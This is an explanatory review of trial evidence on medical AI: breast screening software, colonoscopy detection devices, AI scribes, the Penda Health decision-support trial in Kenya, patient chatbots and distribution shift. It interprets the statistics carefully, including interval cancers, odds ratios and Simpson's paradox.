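Much of the coverage nevertheless presented the 12% as an established benefit. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported "12 per cent fewer interval cancers", and the manufacturer, ScreenPoint Medical, put the same figure in the headline of its *MASAI RCT* (2026). Hall (2026), in *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI*, wrote of "significant decreases". A breast radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) called the 12% reduction a clinically relevant improvement. The patient-education site DenseBreast-info reported fewer interval cancers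 with AI but correctly noted that the differences were not significant.

The AI group also had fewer interval cancers of the more worrying kinds: 75 invasive cancers compared with 89, 38 larger ones compared with 48, and 43 of the more aggressive subtypes compared with 59. Gommers and colleagues present these comparisons as descriptive. Chance alone would produce even the largest relative difference, the "27% fewer" aggressive cancers in Lund University's announcement, more than one time in ten. All three comparisons favour AI, but they aren't three separate pieces of evidence, because the same tumour can be invasive, large and aggressive.

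Tests on stored mammograms had raised hopes of a much larger effect. DenseBreast-info cites studies in which AI picked out 27% to 58% of later interval cancers on mammograms that radiologists had judged normal. In the Norwegian comparison of software versions, Transpara 1.7 gave its top score to 45% of such cancers. But a top score in MASAI only meant that a second radiologist read the mammogram, and both radiologists could still judge it normal. Most women with a top score don't have cancer, so radiologists can't recall them all.

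A newer version of the software may not help detect interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds. Version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that Norwegian radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1% with version 1.7. For interval cancers, the share was practically unchanged at 44.5%.

### Results from other countries

Germany's PRAIM study was much larger than MASAI but not randomised. It covered 463,094 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023, and radiologists used AI for 260,739 of them. Two radiologists read each mammogram in both groups. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes software that tagged some mammograms as normal, flagged others as suspicious as a "safety net", and made no prediction when it was not confident. The manufacturer could update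 the software during the study, so the results cannot be attributed to a single version.

Radiologists using AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, 17.6% more than the 5.7 found without it. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, they recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without. The share of recalled women who had cancer (the positive predictive value of a recall) therefore rose from 14.9% to 17.9%.

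Confounding could explain some of the gain, for example if the more skilled or more enthusiastic radiologists used the software more often. PRAIM still adds to the evidence from MASAI because it involved 119 radiologists and equipment from five manufacturers, whereas MASAI tested one AI system in one country. Radiologists found more cancers with AI in both studies, although the studies used it differently.

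| | Usual number of readers | Cancers found per 1,000 without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI, Sweden (randomised) | Two | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| PRAIM, Germany (not randomised) | Two | 5.7 | 6.7 |
| Danish programme (before and after) | Two | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| Johns Hopkins, US (before and after) | One | 6.7 | 7.0 |

The last row comes from Allegretto's *AI-mammography leads to no significant benefits in single-reader study* and is the most relevant to American patients. Researchers at Johns Hopkins compared 24,520 women screened with Transpara 1.7.4 in 2024 and 2025 with 21,630 women screened without it in the two years before. Neither the detection rate nor the recall rate changed significantly. The recall rates, 12.3% before and 12.8% after, were roughly six times the rate in MASAI.

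This result resembles the old findings on CAD, but the study was too small to show that AI doesn't help. The true change in detection could plausibly lie between about 1.2 fewer cancers per 1,000 women and 1.8 more, a range that includes the gain of 1.4 in MASAI. No randomised trial has settled whether a US radiologist working alone gains as much from AI as a Swedish pair does, or gains nothing.

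The Johns Hopkins data also bear on a more radical proposal, to let software clear low-risk mammograms without a radiologist reading them. The software rated 61% of the mammograms as low risk, or about 15,000 women. Radiologists recalled 8.5% of these women, nearly 1,300, and found eight cancers among them, six of them invasive. If the software had cleared this group alone, none of these women would have been recalled, and the eight cancers would have gone undetected at that screening.

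British research published in March 2026 mostly estimated what AI could do rather than measuring what it had done. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested version 1.2 of Google's mammography system on 115,973 stored mammograms from the National Health Service (NHS). The system's sensitivity was 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first radiologist to read each mammogram. Both figures are lower than MASAI's 80.5% because the researchers followed women for 39 months and so counted many cancers that appeared long after the scan. In a simulation, replacing the second radiologist with the software cut reading time by 32% and raised detection by 17.7%. The team then ran the software at 12 sites without letting it affect care, and had to reset its threshold because the new mammograms differed from the old ones. *AI breast cancer screening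 detects 10% more cases* (Pickover, 2026) reported that another system, MIA, could raise detection by 10.4%.

### Are the extra cancers worth finding?

*Overdiagnosis* is the detection of a real cancer that would never have caused symptoms or death, either because it grows very slowly or because the woman would have died of something else first. The diagnosis can only harm her, since she may have surgery, radiotherapy and years of worry for no benefit. Doctors can't tell which of their patients are overdiagnosed, because they treat nearly everyone whose cancer they find.

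A rise in detection is therefore ambiguous. In MASAI, radiologists with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 were diagnosed before their next screening was due. In total, there were 7.95 diagnoses per 1,000 women in the AI group and 6.76 in the other. Because the women were randomised, the two groups should have started with about the same number of tumours, so roughly 1.2 women per 1,000 in the AI group had a diagnosis that they would not yet have had without AI.

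Some of these women probably had a cancer that the next screening round would have found at a later stage, when it would have been harder to treat. For them, AI brought the diagnosis forward by about two years, which may or may not have improved their chances. Others may have been overdiagnosed. Chance may also have widened the gap.

The improvement in sensitivity doesn't settle this, although it was statistically significant. The researchers count a cancer as caught if radiologists found it at screening and as missed if it appeared in the interval:

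Sensitivity with AI = 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or about 80.5%

If the interval cancer rate had stayed at 1.76, sensitivity would still have risen to 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.76), or about 78%. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore comes from the additional cancers found at screening. These would raise sensitivity even if finding them helped no one, for example because the tumours were harmless.

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, argues that the extra cancers suggest a real benefit, because most were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. This is somewhat reassuring, as sensitivity in MASAI rose for invasive cancer but not for cancer in situ, whereas the old CAD software had mainly added in situ cases. But a small invasive cancer that has not spread may be either a successful early diagnosis or a slow-growing tumour,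 so the panel's argument makes it less likely that most of the extra cancers were harmless but does not show how many were.

Sánchez points out that none of MASAI's three analyses included overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer as an outcome. Researchers usually estimate overdiagnosis by continuing to count the cancers diagnosed in both groups over the following years. If AI only brings diagnoses forward, the total in the group screened without AI should catch up as its tumours grow and are found. Any excess that remains in the AI group is overdiagnosis.

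That comparison may already be getting harder to make. Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have started to use AI in screening. Once women in the comparison group also have AI-supported mammograms, radiologists will find their slow-growing tumours, and the number of tumours found in the two groups will converge even if many of them are harmless.

The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world's largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that the NHS has begun recruiting for EDITH, a larger trial in England that will invite nearly 700,000 women. It will take three years and cost £10 million, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). Its size could help answer the question MASAI left open. If half of the women had AI support and interval cancers were as common as in Sweden, a true 12% fall would mean about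 540 interval cancers in the AI group instead of 615, a difference unlikely to arise by chance.

AI can also help decide who needs a better test than a mammogram. In the ScreenTrustMRI trial, software picked out women whose mammograms looked normal but whose cancer risk seemed high. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports that the rate of "early detection failure" was more than five times lower among those who then had an MRI than among those who did not. Since the software had rated both groups as high-risk, the comparison measures how much MRI helps these women. It doesn't show whether AI chooses them better than a simpler rule, such as offering MRI to women with very dense breasts.

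### Finding more growths in the bowel

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for cancer and for *adenomas*, benign growths that sometimes become cancerous. The doctor can remove adenomas during the procedure, so colonoscopy can prevent cancer as well as find it. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI devices for colonoscopy analyse the live video and highlight possible growths on the screen.

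Early randomised trials showed large gains in detection rates. Sánchez describes one trial of 685 patients in which the rate rose from 40.4% to 54.8%, and another of 1,058 patients in which it rose from 20.3% to 29.1%.

A much larger study from the US Veterans Health Administration tested whether the gain also occurs in routine care. Calafiore (2026) reports in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* that researchers analysed more than 334,000 colonoscopies at 42 facilities that received GI Genius, a device made by Medtronic, and 97 that did not. The facilities that received it were chosen at random, so the evidence is stronger than that from most field studies.

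| Adenoma detection rate | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilities with the device | 50.7% | 54.9% | +4.2 points |
| Facilities without it | 51.8% | 51.1% | −0.7 points |

Detection fell by 0.7 percentage points at the facilities without the device, and would probably have fallen similarly at the others had they not had it. The device's estimated effect is therefore 4.2 − (−0.7) = 4.9 percentage points, slightly more than a simple before-and-after comparison would give. This assumes that detection would otherwise have followed the same trend in both sets of facilities, which is reasonable given the random selection.

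Calafiore reports the same result as a 22% increase in the *odds* of detection, which sounds much bigger. Odds are the number of patients with an adenoma found divided by the number without, and for common events they rise by a larger percentage than the detection rate does. The expected detection rate without the device was about 50.0%. The actual rate was 54.9%, so doctors found an adenoma in about 10% more patients, or one extra patient in every 20.

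Doctors with low detection rates seemed to benefit too. Of those who had been below 40%, 55% reached 40% or more once they had the device, compared with 20% at the other facilities. The 20% probably includes some regression to the mean. The device did not increase detection of *sessile serrated lesions*, flat, easily missed growths that can also become cancerous. In a survey, half of the doctors said it produced too many false positives, and some worried about relying on it too much.

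COLO-DETECT, a randomised trial of the same device at 12 NHS hospitals in England, found a larger effect. According to The Hospitalist, doctors found adenomas in 56.6% of patients when they used the device and 48.4% when they did not, an adjusted difference of 8.3 percentage points with a confidence interval of 3.9 to 12.7. They also found more sessile serrated lesions with the device. Medtronic funded the trial. The doctors knew which group each patient was in, so some may have searched harder when the device was on.

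The veterans' study may have found a smaller effect simply because it measured the effect of making the device available, whereas COLO-DETECT required the device to run throughout the inspection of the bowel. Any doctors who switched the device off or ignored it would have reduced the effect measured in the veterans' study. The two results are also statistically compatible, since 4.9 lies within COLO-DETECT's confidence interval.

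A third trial, CADLY2, fell short of its target. It tested a different device, Fujifilm's CAD EYE, in people with Lynch syndrome, an inherited condition that greatly raises the risk of bowel cancer. Hüneburg, van Bokhorst and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-assisted detection and optical differentiation of colorectal lesions in Lynch syndrome*, analysed 733 patients at nine specialist centres. Doctors found adenomas in 33.8% of patients examined with the device and 30.9% of those examined without it (odds ratio 1.14, confidence interval 0.83 to 1.57).

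The trial was too small to rule out a benefit for these patients. The true effect could be anything from a loss of about four percentage points to a gain of nearly ten, so even an effect as large as COLO-DETECT's remains possible. Robert Hüneburg suggests in AGA's *AI assistance does not improve adenoma detection in Lynch syndrome, trial finds* that AI may add little when experts already examine the bowel slowly and carefully, as they did in this trial, where inspections lasted about 15 minutes. That is plausible, but in the veterans' study the benefit did not depend on a doctor's specialty or years since qualifying. The type of growth and the make of device also differed between studies, so experience is only one of several possible reasons for the different results.

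### What is an extra adenoma worth?

These trials used adenoma detection as a surrogate for cancers prevented, which none of them counted. The reasoning is that removing an adenoma removes a possible future cancer. Doctors who find more adenomas tend to have fewer patients who later develop bowel cancer. But doctors who find many adenomas unaided may also clean and inspect the bowel more thoroughly, and a device that highlights suspicious areas on a screen doesn't make a hurried doctor more thorough.

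A three-millimetre adenoma counts as much towards the detection rate as a large one, although it is much less likely to become cancer. In the 685-patient trial that Sánchez describes, the gain was mostly in adenomas smaller than 10 millimetres. Nabil Mansour, a gastroenterologist who uses such a device, told The Hospitalist that most studies show an improvement mainly for growths under five millimetres, and that nobody knows whether finding them will reduce cancers or deaths.

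The benefit could therefore be large or almost nothing. Suppose doctors use the device in 10,000 colonoscopies and, as in the veterans' study, find adenomas in 490 more patients. If one in 50 of those patients would otherwise have developed bowel cancer, the device prevents about ten cancers. If the share is one in 1,000, it probably prevents none. Both of these shares are invented, but the detection rate would be the same with either. Either way, 490 more people would have a growth removed, with a small risk of bleeding, and many would return for follow-up colonoscopies sooner. Removing growths that would never have become cancer is a form of overdiagnosis.

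Calafiore reports that a large cluster-randomised trial under way in Europe should show how the devices affect bowel cancer cases and deaths. Because an adenoma usually takes years to turn into cancer, the results will take years, and the devices in use by then will probably be newer than the ones in the trial. If fewer people in the AI group develop cancer, hospitals will have a much better reason to judge those newer devices by their detection rate. If doctors find more adenomas in the AI group but just as many people develop cancer, most of the extra adenomas did not need to be removed.

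## Do AI scribes and language-model assistants help clinicians and patients?

In the main studies, AI scribes saved clinicians an average of a few minutes to about 20 minutes a day on their notes. Clinicians who use scribes also report less burnout, though probably not mainly because of the time saved. Language-model assistants that comment on a clinician's decisions have reduced the errors that other doctors find in the records, but a randomised trial in Kenya did not show that patients recovered better.

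### How much time do scribes save?

In a study by the researcher Kevin Pearlman, clinicians with an AI scribe spent just over 15% less time writing notes than similar colleagues without one. US doctors spend an average of 2.3 hours on documentation for every eight hours of patient care, according to *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* by Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, and 15% of that is about 20 minutes. This is less than in the example Pearlman gives in UChicago Medicine's *Studies suggest ambient AI saves time, reduces burnout and fosters patient connection*, where a clinician who sees 20 patients a day and saves two or three minutes on each would save 40 to 60 minutes.

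*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), a randomised trial at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), found a smaller effect. The trial assigned 238 doctors to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a rival product called Nabla or their usual way of writing notes, and ran for two months from November 2024. A copy of its registration on Syfrah states that Nabla used language models such as GPT-4, a model from 2023.

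Compared with the control group, writing time per note fell by 9.5% with Nabla (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%) and by 1.7% with DAX. The DAX result could easily be due to chance, although the data are also consistent with a saving of 9.4%. According to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, time per note fell by 41 seconds for doctors with Nabla and by 18 seconds for doctors without a scribe over the same period. The 23-second difference comes to less than eight minutes over 20 notes.

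The average saving was small partly because doctors used Nabla in only 29.5% of their visits. If all the time saved came from those visits, Nabla saved nearly 80 seconds in each, and a doctor who used it for all 20 patients might save 26 minutes. But doctors probably used the scribe where they expected it to help most, so the real figure would be lower.

Clinicians in a stepped-wedge trial at the University of Wisconsin, which gave the scribe Abridge to 66 clinicians in three waves, used it much more often. They spent about 22 fewer minutes a day on notes (confidence interval 10 to 33 minutes), according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*.

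Work outside normal hours fell by half an hour a day in the main analysis, but this result depended on a few extreme values. Afshar and Baumann's (2026) slides on the trial, *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, show that the reduction shrank to 11 minutes and was no longer statistically significant without the top 3% of observations. The saving on notes hardly changed in a similar check. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Trial Finds Ambient AI Notetaking Reduces Healthcare Practitioner Burnout* reported 30 minutes less documentation a day, which is closer to the less robust after-hours result than to the measured saving on notes.

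The largest of the three studies was not randomised. Rotenstein and colleagues compared 1,809 clinicians who got access to a scribe (Ambience, DAX Copilot or Abridge) at five US academic health systems with 6,772 who did not, between June 2023 and August 2025. For every eight hours of scheduled patient care, access was associated with 16.0 fewer minutes of documentation (a 10% reduction) and 13.4 fewer minutes in the health record overall (3%). Work outside normal hours did not change significantly.

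| Study | Product | Design | Time saved on notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* | Nabla | Randomised | 23 seconds per note, or about 8 minutes per 20 notes |
| *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* | DAX Copilot | Randomised | No significant saving |
| Afshar and Baumann | Abridge | Randomised stepped-wedge | 22 minutes per day |
| Rotenstein and colleagues | Ambience, DAX Copilot, Abridge | Comparison with non-users | 16 minutes per eight patient hours |

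Some summaries of the five-hospital study mistakenly report a time saving many times larger than the study found. *Ambient artificial intelligence scribes reduce clinician documentation time* (Shroff, 2026) gives it as 16 minutes per visit. That is impossible, because clinicians spent only 2.7 hours on documentation per eight patient hours before they got the scribe, and saving 16 minutes a visit would have eliminated all of that time by the tenth patient. The actual saving is one minute per visit for a clinician with 16 half-hour appointments in a day.

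In the five-hospital study, clinicians who used the scribe for at least half of their visits saved 27 minutes on documentation. This suggests heavier use brings a larger benefit, but the clinicians who found the scribe most helpful may simply have used it more. At four of the five sites, clinicians had also chosen whether to have a scribe. Rotenstein and colleagues partly addressed this problem by comparing each scribe user's change over time with that of colleagues without a scribe, but they could not rule out that the volunteers would have become faster anyway.

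The time an AI scribe saves also depends on what it replaces. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* reviews a small study in which emergency doctors spent 4.3 minutes in the notes section per adult patient with Abridge and 1.8 minutes with a human scribe. A hospital that replaces human scribes with software may therefore save money but leave its doctors spending more time on notes. In another emergency department, notes took 28% less time with DAX, but doctors used it for only 11% of eligible patients, and the most frequent tenth of users accounted for 70% of those patients.

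### Why burnout may fall more than time does

In the Wisconsin trial, clinicians' scores for exhaustion and disengagement fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale, and the share with high work exhaustion fell from 56% to 35%. These changes are large relative to the 22 minutes saved each day.

The UCLA trial offers better evidence that something besides saved time helps reduce burnout. Doctors with DAX improved about as much as doctors with Nabla on a burnout scale from 10 to 50 (2.8 and 2.7 points), although DAX saved them hardly any time. Rebecca Mishuris, senior author of the five-hospital study, says in Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* that the minutes saved are unlikely to fully explain the fall in burnout found in earlier research.

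A scribe can make a doctor's work less tiring even when it doesn't save time. A doctor who types during a visit has to listen, decide what matters and put it into words at the same time. With a scribe, the doctor can look at the patient and correct a draft afterwards. Afshar and Baumann's team interviewed ten of the Wisconsin clinicians, who described paying more attention to patients and having less mental effort and stress. Clinicians in *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* also reported paying more attention to patients, and the share with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days.

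That last study had no comparison group, so part of the fall may be regression to the mean among people who signed up when they felt especially burnt out. The two trials avoid this problem, but their participants knew whether they had a scribe and rated their own well-being, so those who wanted to keep the software may have given more positive answers. Nearly all of the ten Wisconsin interviewees said they would be disappointed, or would consider leaving, if the hospital took it away. But general enthusiasm should also have raised the Wisconsin clinicians' scores for professional fulfilment, and these rose by only 0.14 points, which did not meet the trial's threshold for significance.

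Gong, Bang and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, pooled three studies and found that the odds of burnout were about half as high with a scribe (odds ratio 0.47, 95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.86). They rated the certainty of the evidence as low. Their estimate for a new hospital ranges from almost no burnout to almost four times the odds, because three small studies are too few to show reliably how much the effect varies. They also warn that scribes may replace the effort of writing with the effort of checking fluent text for mistakes. None of the 21 studies in their review measured that effort with a validated instrument. The added work may be substantial for some clinicians; one said in a TIME article that the scribe added one to two hours of work a day.

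None of the three main studies measured whether patients' health improved. In Wisconsin, the researchers interviewed 20 patients, who found their clinicians more attentive and the notes easier to read. They had invited 856 patients, so the 20 who took part may have been unusually interested or satisfied.

### Errors in the notes

Doctors in the UCLA trial reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally" with both products. The most common were omissions and wrong pronouns. Omissions are harder to catch, because the doctor has to remember what the patient said to notice that it's missing from the draft. The trial recorded one mild safety event.

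Researchers at the Veterans Health Administration gave recordings of five standardised primary care visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 people, and 30 human raters scored the notes. HealthDay's *Lower Quality Scores Seen for AI Versus Human Generated Visit Notes* (2026) reports that the AI notes scored lower than the human notes in all five cases. The AI notes were especially weak on thoroughness, organisation and usefulness (UW Medicine, 2026). The Hospitalist reports that the scribes performed poorly when there was background noise or the clinician wore a mask, and cites a 2025 study in which five scribes made an average of three potentially harmful errors per case.

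These results are not as bad as they look, because a doctor is supposed to correct the draft before signing it. But each correction takes time, so a product whose drafts need many corrections will save little.

The Wisconsin team reported much better quality, with average scores between 3.97 and 4.99 out of 5. However, a language model scored the notes, and it may overlook the same things as the model that wrote them. The two tests also used different scales and notes, so their scores are not directly comparable. The Wisconsin team adds that the vendor can update a scribe without warning, so the software a hospital tests in week 2 may have changed by week 15.

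### Who gains from the billing?

US insurers pay more for a visit when the note documents a more complicated problem, so a fuller note can raise a hospital's income even if the care is the same. In Wisconsin, professional coders checked how well the billing diagnoses matched the notes. Notes written with the AI scribe scored 6.9 on a ten-point scale, compared with 5.9 for notes that clinicians wrote themselves.

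Rotenstein and colleagues estimated that an AI scribe brought in an extra $167 per clinician per month at Medicare's rates. Clinicians with a scribe saw about one more patient every two weeks, and some may also have billed for more complex visits. A study at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) also found higher revenue, but a researcher cautions in a UCSF summary that the gain could come from more care or from different coding. An extra appointment helps a patient who was waiting for one, whereas a higher code for the same appointment moves money from insurers to hospitals. The higher code may still be legitimate if the doctor had previously billed for less than the work involved.

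Wisconsin found a clearer saving by replacing remote human scribes with AI. Afshar and Baumann report that the number of its clinicians using human scribes fell from 250 to 35, and that costs fell by $4.4 million.

### An assistant that checks the clinician's work

The Kenyan clinic network Penda Health uses AI Consult, a tool that comments on whether a clinician's decision was right, rather than recording it as a scribe does. Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma and often no senior colleague to ask.

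Penda's earlier attempts shaped the design. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a first version that gave advice only when the clinician clicked a button, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. The next version runs in the background. When the clinician finishes typing in an important field, such as the diagnosis, the software sends OpenAI's GPT-4o the record so far and instructions based on Kenyan guidelines. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concern, yellow means advice the clinician can choose to open, and red opens a window the clinician must acknowledge.

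The timing of the advice was important. Penda first considered running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and was reluctant to change it. Penda also chose GPT-4o over slower models that reason at greater length, because late advice would have been useless.

Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult at 15 clinics. Independent doctors who read a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. It prevented one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14. By those figures, the reviewers found a diagnostic error in about a third of visits without the tool and a treatment error in more than half. Many of these errors must have been minor, because only 3.8% of patients in the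 AI group and 4.3% in the other group said in follow-up calls that they were not feeling better. The difference between the groups could be due to chance.

Penda and OpenAI employees ran this study. The reviewers also judged care from the written record, which the tool was designed to improve. If a warning prompts a clinician to record a temperature they had already taken, the record improves even though the care hasn't changed.

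### The randomised trial

A team led from Kenyan and British research institutes then tested AI Consult in a cluster-randomised trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026). The team randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool between April and July 2025. The tool still used GPT-4o, in its May 2025 release. The analysis covered 9,347 patients.

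The main outcome was *treatment failure* within 14 days, which included coming back with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to more advanced care, a missed diagnosis, a harmful prescription and death. Researchers telephoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which group each patient was in, and a panel of Kenyan family doctors decided which events counted.

| | With AI Consult | Without |
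|---|---|---|
| Patients | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Hospital admissions or deaths | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds ratio for treatment failure was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Because the interval includes 1, the trial did not show a benefit.

The panel also rated the records of 2,000 visits. With AI Consult, the odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high for both the diagnosis and the treatment plan. This agrees with the 2025 study and has the same weakness, since clinicians could copy the tool's suggestions into their notes. More specific measures of care did not improve, so the better ratings may partly reflect better-written plans. Among patients with a fever, for example, 76% got antibiotics with the tool and 79% without it. Among adults with newly diagnosed high blood pressure,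 17% started treatment with the tool and 24% without it, although there were too few of these patients to show a real difference.

The language model cost four cents per patient, excluding the cost of building and maintaining the software. Spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents per patient lower with the tool, but the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance.

### How the raw and adjusted results can disagree

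Treatment failed slightly more often in the AI group, yet the adjusted odds ratio favours AI. Both results can be correct. For example, a trial might take place at two clinics, one of which has sicker patients.

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 20 failures in 2,000 patients (1.0%) | 8 failures in 1,000 patients (0.8%) |
| Clinic B | 40 failures in 1,000 patients (4.0%) | 62 failures in 2,000 patients (3.1%) |
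| Both clinics | 60 failures in 3,000 patients (2.0%) | 70 failures in 3,000 patients (2.3%) |

Patients do better with the tool at both clinics, but the combined failure rate is higher with the tool because two-thirds of the patients who had it came from the clinic where failure is common. Statisticians call this reversal *Simpson's paradox*. An adjusted analysis avoids it by comparing patients mainly with others at the same clinic.

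Something similar probably happened in Nairobi. Agweyu and colleagues randomised clinicians, and with only about six at each clinic, the groups were very uneven by chance. The Pipeline clinic contributed 585 patients without the tool and 90 with it, while Zimmerman contributed 401 without and 1,088 with it. If failures were more common at clinics like Zimmerman, the raw percentages would hide a benefit. Differences between individual clinicians could also hide one.

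The adjusted result is the better estimate, and adjustment for clinic and clinician was part of the main analysis. But it depends on a statistical model fitted to only 196 failures at 16 clinics, or about 12 per clinic. The estimates favoured AI Consult at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker support than 14 independent results would be, because the model calculates each clinic's effect partly from the results at the others.

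### What the "23% decrease" means

NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reported "a 23% decrease in treatment failures" and added that it was not statistically significant. The figure is a decrease in the odds, calculated by subtracting the odds ratio of 0.77 from 1, and its confidence interval runs from a 45% decrease to an 8% increase. Eight more patients had a treatment failure in the AI group than in the other group, though readers will naturally take the 23% to mean that fewer did. The 23% estimates what would have happened if the two groups had been spread evenly over clinics and clinicians.

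The researchers' model gives five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. A true reduction of five would be well worth four cents per patient, but the trial can't distinguish it from no effect.

The trial was too small to reliably detect a modest benefit. It was designed to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%, which is a lot to expect from on-screen advice. Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many patients. The trial would have needed around 50,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2% to 1.55%, a reduction of about 23%.

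Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's authors, gave NPR a much higher figure of about 139,000. He was speaking of treatment failures, but his figure better fits rarer events such as hospital admission and death, for which the paper estimates more than 100,000. In the group without AI Consult, 0.37% of patients went into hospital or died. If the tool prevented 23% of these events, the rate would fall to 0.28%, a difference of less than one patient in 1,000. A trial would need about 140,000 patients to detect that reliably, even before allowing for the similarity of patients who see the same clinician. Penda's clinics see more than 1,000 patients a day, but the trial had to screen 17,626 people to analyse 9,347, so enrolling 140,000 would take months at the least.

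Several plausible reasons could explain why better-rated decisions made so little difference to recovery. About 60% of the patients had a fever or an infection, and many such illnesses clear up whatever the clinician prescribes. Two weeks is too short to show the benefit of treating high blood pressure. Penda already audited its clinicians regularly, which left less to improve. And clinicians fully followed only about a fifth of the red alerts that the panel reviewed.

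Both studies used GPT-4o, which is far weaker than today's models, so a current assistant could do better than their results suggest. Of 1,000 outputs that accompanied red alerts in the trial, the panel judged 42 to be somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate. A stronger model would probably make fewer such mistakes and could also catch problems that GPT-4o missed. But better advice doesn't help a patient whose cold would have cleared up anyway, so a trial of a newer model would still need either many thousands of patients or a group at higher risk to detect a benefit.

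### Chatbots that patients use themselves

When patients consult a chatbot directly, no clinician checks the advice before they act on it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a University of Oxford trial in which 1,298 people in Britain read medical scenarios and had to say what might be wrong and where to seek help. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever source they would normally use at home.

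The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given the scenarios directly. People who used the models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and they did no better than the control group at choosing the right level of care. Participants often left out important details and didn't always recognise the right answer when the chatbot gave it. All three models are now old. A newer one might ask for the missing details, but testing it on complete, well-written cases would not show whether it does.

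*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy et al., 2026) used written cases, not patients, to test a consumer service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The team wrote 60 cases, varied details such as whether a relative played down the symptoms, and collected 960 answers. The service recognised classic emergencies such as stroke, but it recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of the emergency cases. Some of those cases described diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes that needs hospital treatment within hours. Real patients might have asked a second question or gone to hospital regardless of the answer, so the 52% does not measure how often patients would fail to get urgent care.

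## Why does accuracy change from one hospital or year to another?

A clinical model can lose accuracy at a new hospital because the patients, the equipment or the doctors' habits differ from those behind its training data. About half of the intensive-care models that researchers have tested elsewhere lost more than 0.05 in AUROC. But a sepsis model from Duke University in North Carolina still ranked patients well by risk in Ohio, on data recorded four to six years after its training data ended.

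### Three kinds of distribution shift

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use. In the usual notation, x stands for what the model receives about a patient, such as age, pulse and blood results, and y for whether the patient has the condition. Three quantities can then change:

- **The mix of patients, p(x).** A hospital near several nursing homes installs a sepsis model whose training data came mostly from middle-aged people. An 85-year-old with a given set of results may be at the same risk in both places, but the model's estimates for such patients are rough because it had few examples.
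- **How common the condition is, p(y).** Sepsis is rarer in a small-town emergency department than in a university hospital. The patients who have it look the same in both, but there are fewer of them.
- **The link between signs and condition, p(y|x).** This is the chance that a patient with measurements x has the condition. A low white blood cell count can be a sign of sepsis, but in a cancer centre it is often an effect of chemotherapy, so the same result implies a different risk.

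The link between a clinical variable and a disease can differ even between departments of one hospital. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* reports that 95.1% of the clinical variables examined were statistically significantly associated with sepsis in the emergency department, compared with 37.7% in intensive care. Part of that gap may reflect the number of patients, since significance is easier to reach in a large group. But in certain departments, some routine signs of sepsis, including the white cell count, did not distinguish patients who had it from those who didn't. Lactate was the only variable consistently associated with sepsis in all nine departments.

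### When the condition becomes rarer

The hypothetical alert in the first section had a sensitivity of 60%, a specificity of 90% and a PPV of 16% at a prevalence of 3%. Suppose prevalence falls to 1% while sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

| Per 1,000 patients | Prevalence 3% | Prevalence 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 30 | 10 |
| True alerts | 18 | 6 |
| False alerts | 97 | 99 |
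| PPV | 16% | 6% |

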